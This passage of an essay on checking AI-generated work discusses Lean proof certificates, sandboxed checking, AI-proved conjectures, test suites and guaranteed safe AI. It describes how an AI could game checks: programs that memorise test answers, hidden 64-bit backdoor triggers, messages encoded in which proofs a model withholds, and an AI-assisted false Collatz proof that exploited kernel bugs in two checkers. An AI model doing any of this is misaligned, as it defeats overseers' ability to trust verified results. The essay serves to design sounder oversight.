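The drawback is that checking is harder. A pharmacist reading 200 replies written by colleagues is looking for honest mistakes, but a model may shape its text to pass the check and, like someone attempting a prompt injection, can keep trying until something gets through. The check therefore has to be nearly error-free, or the operators have to limit the number of attempts.

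### What a proof checker verifies

The proof assistant Lean comes close to this standard. Its kernel, which checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, regardless of who wrote it or whether the writer understood it.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to fool the user or the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It then describes four increasingly strict checks.

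| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Finds gaps in this proof |
| List of axioms used | Finds gaps in earlier results and extra assumptions |
| Fresh replay of the stored proof | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparator | Guards against code that changes the statement's meaning or attacks the computer |

With Comparator, a person writes the statement to be proved in a file. The AI writes the proof, which can run to millions of lines, but it can't change the statement or how the proof is checked. The software builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the AI has proved the statement in the person's file and not an easier one.

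### Proofs that were on nobody's list

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if a low-degree polynomial turns a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, and its value varies a reasonable amount, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence on the result. If they are right, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until none matters much. A quantum computer would then be unable to answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary one.

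Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that, on a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, because its textbook form moves along the edges of such a shape. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a public project in 2010 to prove or disprove it. OpenAI released a disproof on November 24, 2026. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!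 And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest counterexample it constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts hadn't looked at the proof, but believed the result because of the certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

OpenAI released a third result the same day, on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum is about N × √(log N) in a standard model that counts only weighted sums of two numbers. For a million samples, that could cut the number of operations by a factor of four or five at most. The model doesn't count data movement, so phones and scanners will probably keep the old method.

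Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof on a personal computer, which took about four hours. The rebuild showed no gaps and no added axioms. Ikesan also tried an altered statement, with the exponent 1/3 in place of 1/2, and the check rejected it. Testing any gate this way is sensible, because a checker that accepts everything would also have accepted the real proof.

Nobody had written these proofs, so no option list could have contained them. A selector can supply parts of a proof by picking lemmas from a library, but this works only for theorems that a search program can prove from existing lemmas.

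### Telling the user only that the theorem is true

Huiberts relied on only one bit of information, that Lean had accepted the proof. A cautious operator could release only that bit. People would write the statement, the AI would write the proof, and the user would learn that the theorem is true without seeing any of the proof.

A bit that reports only whether the AI's proof passed the checker is safer than an ordinary yes-or-no answer, because the AI can't use it to lie. If the checker and its axioms are sound, no proof of a false statement will pass, though the AI can still withhold a proof of a true one. It might use that choice to send a short message. If it could prove any of 100 statements, its choice of which to prove could carry up to 100 bits, or about 100 characters of English.

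The proof itself could carry far more. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI-written proof of the hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 24 working years.

Withholding the proof also throws away useful work. An engineer would learn from the single bit that a smaller circuit for the Fourier transform exists, but not how to build it. Proofs can also contain results that nobody asked for. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices. On the way to its main result, the model proved a new lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI missed the significance of this bound. Two outside mathematicians noticed it after publication, which they could not have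 done if OpenAI had released only the single bit.

The user also has to trust the checker. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) argues that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Most people already accept most of mathematics on authority, but an expert who can read a proof has a second way to find errors.

### A certificate covers one statement

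On December 5, 2026, OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres, with a Lean proof that at least one "exotic" sphere exists. An exotic sphere has the same overall shape as the ordinary one, but no smooth correspondence links the two. One such sphere is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). A strict rule that only checked work is released would let the disproof out and hold back the six papers.

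OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 gives some idea of how much work would be held back if only checked work were released. It had 722 papers, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A rule requiring Lean code would have held back roughly 400 papers. Three of those contained a sign error that led to their retraction. Many of the rest are probably right, so the rule would also have delayed a lot of good mathematics until somebody formalized it.

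Having Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked either. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the middle of the paper.

A statement can also be subtly wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but an AI asked to settle the question either way could submit a valid disproof. A user who learned only "disproved" would think that Fermat's Last Theorem was false.

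Most mathematicians who know Lean would spot that error, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked all of the hardest definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since a garbled version would probably have been false.

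The written paper is a separate risk. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI can turn a written proof into a Lean proof that follows a different argument. Its several examples include OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In such cases, Lean's approval of the formal proof is no evidence for the written one, so an operator who releases the paper because the code passed is releasing unchecked text.

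### A false proof that passed

The checker can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof, but it was worthless because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove anything (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

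The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug. Someone had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean's developers released a fix for their own kernel an hour after they learned of its bug. An AI specialized in security then helped them find more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

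This is a clear case of AI-assisted work passing a check without doing the task. Getting past two checkers took two different bugs, so using several checkers still helps if they are up to date and don't share code. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of its design.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind the proof is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof. An AI has now helped to write a checker as well as the work to be checked. That seems acceptable here, because people supervised the work and a checker that the AI didn't write approved it, but it would be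 a bad habit if nobody kept track of which parts depend on which.

### Software and its tests

Most software has no proof, and programmers rely on tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

If a program passes n tests drawn at random from real use, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3/n of cases. After 3,000 passes, it could still fail once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day.

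Even this assumes that nobody wrote the program with those tests in mind. A model that can see the tests could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each one. The program would pass all 3,000 and be useless for anything else. Models have done subtler things to improve a score, such as the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test. Iyengar found that many wrong programs from strong models also pass ordinary tests.

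Keeping the tests secret helps against programs that memorize the answers, but not against a deliberate back door. Suppose a program behaves perfectly unless it receives one particular 64-bit code. At a million random tests per second, finding that code would take about 585,000 years on average.

When a model rewrites an existing program in another language, the old program can serve as the checker. Engineers run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences. They don't have to work out the right answers themselves, so they can run as many comparisons as time and computing power allow. But a rewrite that matches the original also copies its bugs, and the comparisons still cover only a tiny share of possible inputs.

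A proof can cover all of them. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, used AI to translate it from Lean into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the original's checking method. As de Moura notes, bugs could remain in the Lean and Rust compilers, but the two are unlikely to have the same one. Few programs come with a specification precise enough for such a proof.

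Running the check also takes care and computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first step was to put the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete the files of whoever ran it. The check then ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 processor cores to finish.

### Guaranteed safe AI

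Some researchers want to check an AI's actions in the world in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed a general design in 2024. In this design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must produce a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

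For example, an AI might write the control program for an insulin pump. The world model would cover the ways a patient's blood sugar can respond to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any year to be below 0.1%. The pump's maker would install the program only with a proof that it meets this limit.

The main objection is that the proof is about a model of the patient, and the real patient may behave differently. If the proven risk is ε and the chance that the model is wrong about this patient is δ, the real risk can be as high as ε + δ. With ε at 0.1% and δ at 2%, the risk is only guaranteed to be at most 2.1%. Somebody has to estimate δ from real patients, because no proof can supply it.

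Supporters can reply that a world model can include many possible patients instead of a single best guess, and the program then has to be safe for all of them. The pump can also switch to a simple backup program when it detects a reading that the model didn't predict. Both measures reduce the risk, but requiring safety for all the modeled patients may rule out useful treatments, and the switch may come too late.

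Another objection, that proofs take too much work, has become much weaker. Lean's Mathlib library has 2.5 million lines, while Tau Ceti, a library written by AI, already has more than 3 million, according to de Moura. If a proof exists, we can increasingly expect an AI to find it.

Proving that an AI system's outputs are safe is harder when the system acts mainly by talking to people. A proof that a chatbot will never talk anyone into a bad decision would need a world model that predicts how people respond to any sentence, and nobody knows how to write one. The approach therefore looks much more promising for controlling pumps and power grids than for a general assistant.

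The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports this work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which is still open to new funding applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in formal verification, category theory (abstract mathematics that can help combine models) and the social side of introducing such systems. The advances of 2026 mostly help with the verifier. They help much less with the world model, which requires measurements, or the specification, which requires decisions about what people want.

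### Work that has no checker

A Lean certificate shows that a proof is correct, but not that it is clear. The results OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards for many years. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz said it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*.

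People had to explain the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, with some help from AI. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), four researchers arranged the argument around four main steps and related each to earlier work. They accepted weaker numbers than the original to make the ideas clearer, but a checker would register only the weaker theorem.

Research directions are also hard to check. Lean would accept endless true statements such as 2 + 2 = 4, but it can't identify the Riemann hypothesis as a more important problem to work on. An alignment team often has to decide whether an experiment is worth a month of work, and doing the work may be the only real test. The team can let a model write proposals for people to judge, but those people would then be reading unchecked text, and they may choose a persuasive proposal over a good one.

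A program also can't fully check the specification. It can find contradictions, or confirm that the specification implies things people already expect, such as that a pump never delivers a negative dose. But it can't determine from the specification alone whether it captures what people meant. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can always do. Their result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show that an AI will often misread ordinary ones. Still, mathematical writing is unusually precise compared with something like a hospital's idea of a fair rota.

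The hospital's model could produce a rota that follows every rule but gives one nurse all the weekend night shifts. If the hospital added a rule about weekends, the next rota might put the two newest nurses on the ward alone. A manager would notice either problem within a minute of reading the rota, so someone should probably read it before the nurses get it.
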